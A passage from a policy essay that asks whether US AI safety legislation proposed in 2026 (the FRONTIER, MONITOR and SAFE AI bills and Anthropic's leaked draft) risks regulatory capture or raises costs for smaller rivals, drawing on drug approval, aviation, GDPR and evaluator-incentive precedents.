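where *s* is how much drugs differ in danger, *v* is the regulator's uncertainty about the company, and σ² is the amount of random noise in the trials. The model sets *v* at 1 for an unknown company. For a company whose applications have all succeeded, *v* is 1 divided by one more than the number of approvals, so four approved drugs reduce it to 0.2.

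Suppose *s* and σ² are both 1, and the regulator wants to reduce its uncertainty to 0.5. This takes 18 months for the newcomer and 14 for the company with four approvals. The gap can arise even when the drugs are equally safe and the regulator shows no favouritism. A familiar company with a somewhat worse safety record than average can even win approval sooner than an unknown one. A delay that an established company can absorb may also cripple a start-up.

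In Carpenter's model, the first company to reach a market also has an advantage. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures 60% of them. A better drug that cures 70% would help only 28,000 of the 40,000 patients who remain. Patients who already have a treatment stop pressing the regulator for another, so approval of the better drug can take longer. Large companies benefit from this if they tend to enter new markets first.

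Carpenter's model shows that a neutral regulator could produce the pattern that people attribute to capture, but it doesn't show that the FDA was neutral. It does suggest a test, which is to compare firms that have made similar numbers of past applications. If familiarity explains the advantage of large firms, most or all of that advantage should disappear in the comparison. If these firms still get different treatment because of their size, capture becomes more plausible. The model also takes the flow of applications as given, so it leaves out companies that never apply because approval costs too much.

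Protecting an AI safety agency from lobbying would therefore not be enough to give newcomers an equal chance. This also complicates the case for antitrust as a backstop, because the agency's caution could delay a newcomer for years even if no rival had done anything wrong.

### What an AI approval system would share with each agency

*Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers* (1983) distinguishes agencies that screen products, such as the FDA, from agencies that set standards, such as OSHA. According to the article, regulators mostly screen new hazards and set standards for old ones. This gives incumbents some advantage because their existing products escape screening. The advantage would be smaller in AI, where developers replace their best models within months and would soon need approval for the next one.

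The table compares four agencies with a system in which a developer could not release a frontier model until officials had approved it.

| Regulator | Power over entry | Dependence on industry knowledge | Visibility of failures | Organised groups outside the industry's management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Aeronautics Board | Could refuse a route because an incumbent would lose business | Modest; outsiders could compare fares | Low; passengers rarely saw the cheaper flights they were missing | Few speaking for passengers; unions defended the controls |
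| FAA | Can refuse a certificate on safety grounds | High; Boeing staff do some of its work | High, but only after a crash | Pilots' unions, insurers, families of victims |
| OSHA | Indirect, through the cost of compliance | Moderate; inspectors can visit a factory | Mixed; injuries show sooner than disease | Unions |
| FDA | Can keep any new drug off the market | High; companies supply the trial data | High for harmful drugs, lower for delayed ones | Patient groups, often wanting faster approval |
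| AI approval before release | Could keep any covered model off the market | Very high | Low for delayed models; possibly too late for dangerous ones | Safety groups wanting caution, customers wanting access |

An AI approval system's power over entry would most resemble the FDA's. Like the airline board, it could also keep a competitor waiting, but Congress could forbid it to consider how a new entrant would affect existing developers' profits. An excluded developer could then challenge a decision based on that effect. This would remove the most blatant form of the capture Stigler described, though existing developers would still benefit from their familiarity with the regulator.

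An AI regulator's dependence on industry knowledge would be closer to the FAA's. People who propose such a regulator sometimes use the FAA as their model, and they would have to decide how much testing to leave to developers. Anthropic's chief executive has asked for government power to block dangerous models, so the post on the Minerals Management Service is too simple when it warns that the companies best able to advise governments on AI risk also have the clearest interest in toothless rules. But even a company that sincerely wants strict rules can describe its own model too favourably, and an agency without its own experts could not tell.

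If these two features combined, an agency might let the developers it knows best do much of their own testing, as the FAA did with Boeing, while putting unknown developers through a full review. Incumbents would then face weaker oversight and fewer rivals.

Opposition to an AI agency's decisions would be less one-sided than it was at the airline board. Safety groups would attack hasty approvals, and customers would complain about slow ones, as patients do about slow drug approvals. But a developer waiting for its first approval has few customers to complain for it, so pressure for speed would mostly help companies that already have many users.

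AI compares worst with aviation in how visible failures are. Large airlines had about three accidents per million departures in the early 1980s, and decades of such figures let Rose check whether deregulation had made flying more dangerous. An AI agency would have no comparable count of catastrophes. It took two crashes in less than five months to expose the FAA's mistakes over the 737 MAX, and airlines could then stop flying the plane. An AI agency could be lax for years before an accident revealed it, and developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

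## What agencies have been proposed for AI, and how could industry capture them?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. The idea soon lost favour in Washington. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government came to worry more about overregulation and opposed states that tried to regulate frontier AI. Agreement emerged instead on a milder duty for developers to write and publish safety frameworks.

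Anthropic backed the milder approach too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have missed the most important risks. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify a regulator modelled on the FAA. Developers would have to let a qualified outsider test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only on those grounds, with protections against political favouritism.

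*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a broader law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place outside evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how quickly developers could use AI to build better AI, making them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Critics say such plans protect incumbents, and Amodei's September request for antitrust permission made some of them more suspicious.

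### Three bills

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals before it, none of them law. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the oldest, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the 269-page discussion draft it came from. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act dates from 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, was still a discussion draft. Maloy was the only Republican behind the current version of any of the three.

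Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find that the bills they review in *The strongest AI bills yet* all share the same basic structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The bills differ in who tests the models and how much a developer has to prove.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
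| Who tests | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What triggers review | The developer's size (July version) | Plans to release an advanced model | Plans to use a model internally or release it |
| Safety standard | No binding federal standard | Approval required before release | Standards set by the government |
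| Power to block | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model in an emergency (July version) | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can refuse release, with emergency powers almost at once |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act is the most detailed. According to PolicyRisk's summary, it applied to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and put extra duties on those above $5 billion. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) adds that a Commerce official would license the private verifiers and that fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

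The risk of capture depends a good deal on who pays the evaluators. Under the SAFE AI Act, the evaluators would work for the government. Fathom, an organisation that supports private verification, describes the FRONTIER Act as a plan for a competitive marketplace of verifiers, which suggests that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers.

Hashim and colleagues mention no antitrust provision in any of the bills they compare. If the final law contained neither an antitrust exemption nor a savings clause (a provision stating that antitrust law remains in force), judges would have to decide whether Congress meant the new regulator to displace antitrust law, as Judge Greene had to do for the FCC.

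All the sponsors chose the Commerce Department, whose main work is helping American business. The airline board had a similar duty to promote its industry. The department also answers to the president, as the federal antitrust enforcers now do, so a developer with allies in the White House might escape both safety regulation and federal antitrust enforcement.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. This power is unusual, and companies would have strong reasons to influence how CAISI used it. If CAISI set the same limit for every developer, the second-place developer could hardly overtake a leader that improved at the maximum rate. If the limit applied only to the most capable models, the second-place developer could catch up. The choice might be worth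 billions of dollars to the companies involved, and it could depend on a technical definition that few outsiders would read.

### From training to release

Suppose a developer has just trained a new model, under a law that combines features of these bills.

Officials first have to decide whether the law covers the model. Amodei would use computing power as the threshold, but developers keep getting the same performance from less computing, so any fixed number goes out of date. Each company will favour a definition that its own next model narrowly escapes. Updates raise the same problem. The July FRONTIER Act required a public report on any new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and someone has to decide what counts as substantial. The FAA had similar trouble with the new software in the 737 MAX.

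The evaluators then need tests. Developers wrote many of the existing ones, so an agency would probably start from those, much as the FCC based its first telephone rules on the telephone companies' internal standards. A company can offer its test in good faith and still gain from it. If the test assumes the kind of safeguard that company uses, a rival with a different but equally good safeguard might fail.

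Evaluators also depend on the developer for information they cannot get by questioning the finished model, such as records of its training and of incidents before release. Safety groups have little trust in what companies disclose. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations complained that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

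Evaluators placed inside an AI company could see a model while it was still in training and talk to the engineers who built it. But working beside those engineers every day would make cultural capture more likely, and it would be hard to close the revolving door without losing specialists. A waiting period before evaluators could join an AI company seems more practical than a ban.

The evaluators' findings go to the agency, and the public may see only part of them. The July FRONTIER Act let developers remove trade secrets and security details from their published reports. Some redaction is unavoidable, since a full account of how a model could help someone make a pathogen would be dangerous. But it would leave less information for journalists and independent researchers, who might otherwise notice a lenient evaluation.

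The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one blueprint for a system in which government officials decide on model releases, points out that a testing requirement works only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. If a developer may release its model unless officials object in time, a staff shortage weakens oversight. If the developer must wait for approval, as under the MONITOR Act, the shortage causes delays, which hurt new companies most. An incumbent that persuaded Congress to keep the agency's budget small could therefore gain under either rule, from weak oversight of its own models or from delays to its competitors' models.

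Finally, a developer whose model the agency has blocked can appeal, and can easily show a court what it is losing. People who fear a model the agency has approved may struggle to show that it has harmed them, since the harm is a risk of future disaster. Officials who expect lawsuits mainly from developers they have turned down have a reason to approve doubtful models.

### Influence before an agency exists

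Companies can also shape an agency before Congress creates it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences American policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means affecting which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named the capture of academic research, and nine named the management of information. Seven named influence through the media, and seven named influence through the industry's social status.

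The experts worried mostly that capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. These outcomes are closer to corrosive capture than to the barriers to entry that Andrew Ferguson suspects. But the interviews only record what experts believed in 2024, and the number who named a channel of capture doesn't measure how well it works.

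Embedded evaluators may be an example of agenda-setting. Amodei proposed them early in the autumn of 2026. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that truly independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. The SAFE AI Act now includes such evaluators. Even if the idea came from the industry, that would not prove capture. The sponsors made the evaluators government employees, which is stricter than letting companies choose their own monitors.

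Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) treats capture as a problem for AI safety regulation. A handful of companies with billions of dollars at stake fit Stigler's theory well. But the theory also assumes that the public pays little attention to any one rule, and by the autumn of 2026 many people were paying attention to AI bills.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented proposals the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

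The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The July FRONTIER Act used the same figures to define a catastrophic risk.

The procedure for blocking a model was much more controversial. The July FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The judge would have owed no deference to the department or the evaluators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group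 Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry". The draft required the judge to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Outside evaluators would have periodically assessed developers and their models, and would have had to report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. They would have had to register with the department, but could have certified themselves without getting a licence or meeting any standards. Developers could have paid them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

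The draft would also have overridden three frontier AI laws that Anthropic had supported (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315), though not child safety laws. An earlier proposal, the July FRONTIER Act, would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, as Policy Gradients explains. Anthropic's draft went further and would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought the draft would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than under existing law.

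The Commerce Department also could not have tightened the system later, because the draft gave it no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws gone, only Congress could have done so. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding many state rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

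The draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's June essay, which described private evaluators that the government would authorise and inspect, and that would apply "certain standards". Self-certification drops most of that. The court procedure fits the essay better, because Amodei had also asked for protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. Hashim suggests that Anthropic, which the Trump administration had targeted, was mainly trying to protect itself. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thought the company feared enforcement against itself more than a general failure to enforce the rules.

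It is reasonable to fear a vindictive government, and an independent judge is a good protection against one. But Anthropic could have proposed that the Commerce Secretary act first and defend the order in court within days. A company singled out unfairly would then briefly lose sales, but a dangerous model would be unavailable during the hearing.

Hashim also says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act, with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But a month earlier, the groups behind the ARI letter had told the Senate that government should set binding safety standards and that states should stay free to go further. Anthropic's draft included neither, which helps explain the anger.

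Within days, the company planned to revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

Under Carpenter and Moss's tests, capture requires policy to have moved towards the industry's interest. On state law, policy moved the other way, because none of the December bills overrides stronger state rules. So the leaked draft is good evidence of what one frontier developer wanted in October, but not of capture. It also doesn't look like an attempt to keep rivals out, because its evaluators would have been lenient with start-ups as well as with Anthropic. If Congress had passed it, the more likely failure would have been corrosive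 capture, which antitrust law can do little about.

Publicity seems to have made a difference, and an agency will usually get less of it. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors used a November press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), to ask for comments on their plans. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and the officials working out the details until then would hear from the companies more often than from anyone else.

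### Private evaluators and regulatory markets

Some people hope to reduce capture by giving less of the work to government. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed one way to do this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators, which compete for its business. The government can revoke the licence of a regulator that fails to achieve the outcomes.

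Supporters expect less capture partly because a private evaluator can pay salaries closer to those of AI companies, so it should depend less on a developer's engineers to explain its models. A company that wins over one evaluator also has not won over the others. The government's job becomes simpler, because it can check the work of a few evaluators instead of testing every model itself. Competition might also produce better tests, if evaluators gain business by testing faster without missing dangers.

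Evaluators have a financial reason to be lenient, because developers choose them and the people a bad model might harm do not. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $10 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report has a 50% chance of driving that developer away. A harsh report then costs the evaluator $5 million on average. If the evaluator would lose a licence worth $50 million when officials discovered its leniency, being lenient is still more profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. Most dangerous models will not cause a disaster in any particular year, so accidents alone would seldom expose a lenient evaluator. Anthropic's draft says the fee must not depend on the result, but such a rule doesn't remove the problem, because the developer can still choose another evaluator next year.

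An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the method of payment can matter. Industrial plants there had been hiring their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The auditors were still private companies, so the improvement came from changing who chose, paid and checked them.

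Congress could copy this for AI by charging developers a levy and letting the agency assign evaluators. But repeating a pollution measurement is much easier than checking a judgement that a model would not help build a weapon. A market also needs enough customers to support several evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and thinks government testing could be faster and more independent at that scale. With so few clients, an evaluator could lose much of its income by offending one of them.

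Government testers would lack that commercial motive, but a president could dismiss their superiors or Congress could cut their budget. A mixed system might be harder to capture, with private evaluators running most tests and a small government team repeating some without warning. The team would need direct access to the models, since checking only the evaluators' paperwork would leave it relying on the same information from the companies.

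Developers may start choosing their own evaluators before Congress settles any of this. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

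## Do AI safety rules keep out smaller rivals?

The accusation that AI safety rules protect incumbents predates the bills now before Congress. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's term "bootleggers" to chief executives who would profit from rules shielding a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors" from start-ups and open-source developers. That October Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models.

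Trump administration officials repeated this charge. Vice President JD Vance suggested at a Paris summit in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy".

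In August 2026 Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said that any AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. He said it would hobble the technology industry, "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Jeremy Kahn, 2026) reports these objections and Sacks's view that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

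On 30 November Sacks called Amodei's new outline for a law obvious "regulatory capture". He argued, as quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models. He also wrote that it "does not work at all" for "the long tail of small custom models" spreading through businesses.

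Only the November objection concerns small rivals. A queue would delay large and small developers alike, and the point about China has little to do with competition inside the United States. A safety law makes developers write documents, hire evaluators and perhaps wait for approval. The largest developers can easily pay for this, but start-ups raise less money or are never founded, and customers end up with fewer alternatives. This could happen even if officials were honest and the large developers truly feared their own models.

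### How an incumbent can profit from a cost

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might welcome higher costs. A company that cuts its prices to ruin a competitor loses money first and has to hope to recover it later. If it raises the competitor's costs instead, the competitor must charge more or sell less straight away, and the strategy can work even if the competitor stays in business. The company can gain even if its own costs rise, as long as the market price rises enough to cover the increase.

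Suppose small developers sell a unit of AI work at cost, for $10. A large developer also charges $10, but its cost is only $6, so it makes $400 million on 100 million units. A new rule then adds $1 a unit to the small developers' costs and 20 cents to the large one's, and the price rises to $11. If the large developer loses 5% of its sales, it makes $4.80 on each of 95 million units, or $456 million, which is $56 million more than before the rule raised its costs.

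The example works only because small developers were holding the price down. If customers didn't see small models as a substitute, burdening small developers would leave the price at $10, and the large developer would just pay an extra 20 cents. Sacks thinks small models do hold prices down. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* mentions his earlier argument that specialised models put pressure on the large providers by being cheaper and faster.

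Many safety duties impose a fixed cost, which takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A $2 million cost, for example, is 40% of revenue for a firm earning $5 million a year but 0.004% for one earning $50 billion. A cost of 40% of revenue would drive firms out and discourage others from starting. This is the main way a fixed cost raises prices, since it doesn't make serving the next customer more expensive.

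### What a size threshold changes

Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies. Amodei made that point on X in August 2026, telling critics that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". The table compares three laws with the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June. Computing power here means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

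| Law or proposal | Computing power | Company size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in revenue, for the full duties | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in revenue, for the full duties | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents |
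| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵, as a presumption | No minimum | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on research and development | Publish test results and risk reports; hire an independent evaluator; possible government power to block |

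The revenue threshold largely removes the concern raised by the earlier arithmetic. A company that has just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of it on a $2 million compliance cost. Even if compliance cost ten times as much, the share would be 4%, which would hurt but would be unlikely to put a company of that size out of business.

Under SB 53, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but earns less than $500 million must still publish basic information about the model, report serious safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Amodei was therefore not quite right when he said that the law completely exempts companies below its revenue threshold. These companies are exempt from the more expensive requirements to write a full safety framework and publish risk assessments. A company that stays below 10²⁶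 operations has no obligations under the law, whatever its revenue.

The EU AI Act protects small developers less. A start-up that trains a model using more than 10²⁵ operations takes on the duties for systemic risk even if it has no customers, unless it persuades the European Commission that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The Act does encourage simpler ways for small companies to comply.

Sacks mostly objects to where the computing threshold is set. In October, he said some ideas in Anthropic's leaked draft bill could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later pointed out that 10²⁵ operations is about a hundredth of what the leading models use.

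A rough calculation shows how much the computing threshold matters. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. Reaching 10²⁷ costs $1.4 billion. These figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and data, but including them would not change the ratio much.

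Forecasts suggest that fixed compute thresholds will eventually cover many models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the number steadier. They expected a law covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far to catch about 14 to 16 new models a year.

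Anthropic's framework deals with the same problem by adding a test of company size. A start-up that spent $14 million on training would be exempt unless it also met the revenue or research threshold. Anthropic's earlier *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested a lower revenue threshold, around $100 million, and asked start-ups for their views. But the framework also calls for a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry and others. A start-up that is exempt today would have to follow those reviews, and incumbents would have more staff to take part in them.

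### Who would still bear the cost?

A company close to the frontier may have little revenue but would still count as a covered developer under Anthropic's framework once it spent $1 billion a year on research. It could easily afford $2 million for compliance, which would be 0.2% of that spending. Limits on the pace of development could matter much more. Amodei says his preferred version would slow only the very best models, not those of companies that are catching up. That would make it easier for a challenger to catch the leader than to overtake it, because the same limit would apply to the challenger once it drew level.

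Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, face a problem that a revenue-based exemption would not solve for the larger ones. One option in Anthropic's framework would let an agency, in extreme cases, make a developer restrict access to a model already in use. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do that quickly, but one that has published the weights can't do it at all. It also can't see how people use the model or stop them from removing its safeguards, so its risk assessment has to account for more risk. These differences in danger are real, and equal treatment would ignore them. But because of them, a neutral rule could end open-weight releases near the frontier while barely affecting the companies that sell access, and open-weight models are often the cheapest competition those companies have.

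Most AI start-ups build on a model that another company trained. A size threshold spares them the direct duties, and a large developer's compliance bill is too small a share of its revenue to raise their costs much. They suffer more if officials delay or withdraw the model they depend on. They could also become regulated developers by modifying it. As an indicative limit, the European Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. SB 53 counts fine-tuning towards its 10²⁶ threshold but is less clear about a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. Clarifying this could help small businesses more than raising the revenue threshold would.

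### Disclosure, testing and approval

Disclosure rules cost a newcomer less than any other kind of rule. A careful developer will already have much of the information, and publishing it costs about the same however many users the model has.

Testing costs more, and the cost depends on how many models the law makes a company test. Suppose a full evaluation costs $500,000. A large developer with four models would pay $2 million, while a small firm that has made 200 custom models for business customers would pay $100 million, which would put it out of business. This example is the strongest argument for Sacks's November objection, but it no longer applies if the law requires tests only for powerful new base models. Amodei says he has argued for lighter tests of models behind the frontier. Exempting small models also carries a risk, however. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have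 long worried about small models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain.

Most official estimates of compliance costs are for a different kind of AI rule. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected the requirements for a typical "high-risk" system, worth about €170,000, to cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance, or 5 to 9% of the system's value in total. The study behind its estimates found that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. Those are heavy fixed costs for a firm earning €1 million. But "high-risk" in the Act refers to uses such as screening job applicants and scoring credit, and many of the firms that sell such systems are small. The figures support Sacks's general point about fixed costs but offer little evidence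 about frontier models.

Requiring approval before release could cost a newcomer far more than requiring disclosure or testing, because the newcomer has to pay its staff while it waits. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and waits four months for a decision loses $40 million, twenty times the compliance bill in the earlier example. An incumbent can keep selling its previous model during the same wait. So the "long queues" that Sacks predicted in August would protect incumbents more than the fixed costs he complained about in November, though he presented the queues mainly as a danger to the whole American industry.

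None of the three laws in the table requires prior approval, but the pressure is towards stricter rules. In November 2026 California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A shutdown power used only in emergencies would not make companies queue for approval.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

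The closest measured precedent is a privacy law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018 and restricted how companies could handle personal data. Websites depend on outside vendors for advertising, audience measurement and similar services, and many of these vendors collect data about visitors. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the GDPR took effect.

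One week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so vendor concentration rose by 17% (for example, from 0.20 to 0.234 on an index economists use). Most of the increase came from vendors that handled personal data, and among these, the ones that gained relative share belonged to Google and Facebook. Consent pop-ups did not cause the increase.

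By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and their concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, except in advertising, the category regulators were watching most closely. This could mean that the law did little lasting harm to competition. It could also mean that websites stopped worrying once they saw few penalties, in which case stricter enforcement would have produced a more lasting increase in concentration.

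The study has limits as evidence about AI. It measures how many websites use a vendor, not the vendor's revenue or the quality of its service. The sudden change in the first week is easy to attribute to the law, but websites were also changing vendors for other reasons, which makes the later months harder to interpret. The GDPR covered small companies, whereas the American frontier laws exempt most of them. Privacy regulators also wanted websites to share less data, so some of the loss of vendors was intended.

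The mechanism is the part that best applies to AI. Small vendors lost business because their customers dropped them, possibly for fear of being held responsible for a vendor's mistakes. Exempting small AI developers would not stop customers from avoiding them for the same reason. A hospital choosing between a certified model from a large company and an uncertified one from an exempt start-up may well pick the certified model to reduce its own legal risk. Letting exempt companies obtain the same certificate voluntarily and at low cost would help more than the exemption alone.

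*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, also offers some evidence about companies that never start. It studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that GDPR led about a third of existing apps to leave and that the number of new ones fell by half. An app can cost very little to make, so even a modest legal burden could put its developer off, whereas a frontier model is extremely expensive to make.

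### Competition in industries with safety rules

Jeremy Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, argues that Sacks exaggerates the effect of safety regulation on competition. He cites a joke by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, and adds that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn concedes that big chains probably comply more easily than independent owners, but he thinks the public is still better off with food safety rules.

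The restaurants show that safety rules and competition can coexist, but they are an easier case than AI. Opening a restaurant takes little money by the standards of AI, and a cook can add a new dish to the menu without the city's approval. We also can't tell from the number of restaurants how many there would be under lighter rules. Kahn's other example, carmaking, is closer to AI because it needs a lot of capital. He accepts that the car industry is somewhat concentrated but says regulation is not the main reason. American carmakers certify their own new models as meeting federal safety standards, and the government tests some cars afterwards. The comparison therefore supports clear standards and later checks better than it supports an approval system.

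Amodei's remaining reply is that AI would be concentrated even without regulation, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. He thinks open-weight models help only a little, since whoever has the most chips can make the best use of those models. His argument is hard to dispute at the frontier. If a training run costs $1.4 billion, $2 million for compliance adds about 0.14%, which will not stop a company that can pay for the run.

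The same reply is weak at 10²⁵ operations, where $2 million would add 14% to a $14 million run. A second barrier to entry can also do harm where one already exists. If computing costs leave room for only five or six serious competitors, losing one to an approval delay hurts competition more than losing one restaurant out of 3,000.

### Motive, effect and justification

Accusers and defenders both tend to argue about motive, where the evidence is mixed. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that in March 2026 even Sacks, while objecting to a "permissioning regime" for chips and models, said Anthropic might want one for ideological reasons rather than to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. This is some evidence of sincerity, because slowing only itself does not raise its rivals' costs. Hashim, however, thought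 the leaked draft bill read as though business interests had won out over safety. A company can also have both motives.

A rule's effect on competitors doesn't depend on why people supported it. Drug approval hurt small firms' research badly, and Carpenter's model shows how this could happen without lobbying. For frontier AI, disclosure duties with a high revenue threshold probably exclude almost nobody. A low computing threshold with no revenue test would burden some real competitors, and requiring approval before release would burden more. These predictions are based on the costs of compliance. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so researchers have had little time to measure whether it changed who enters the market.

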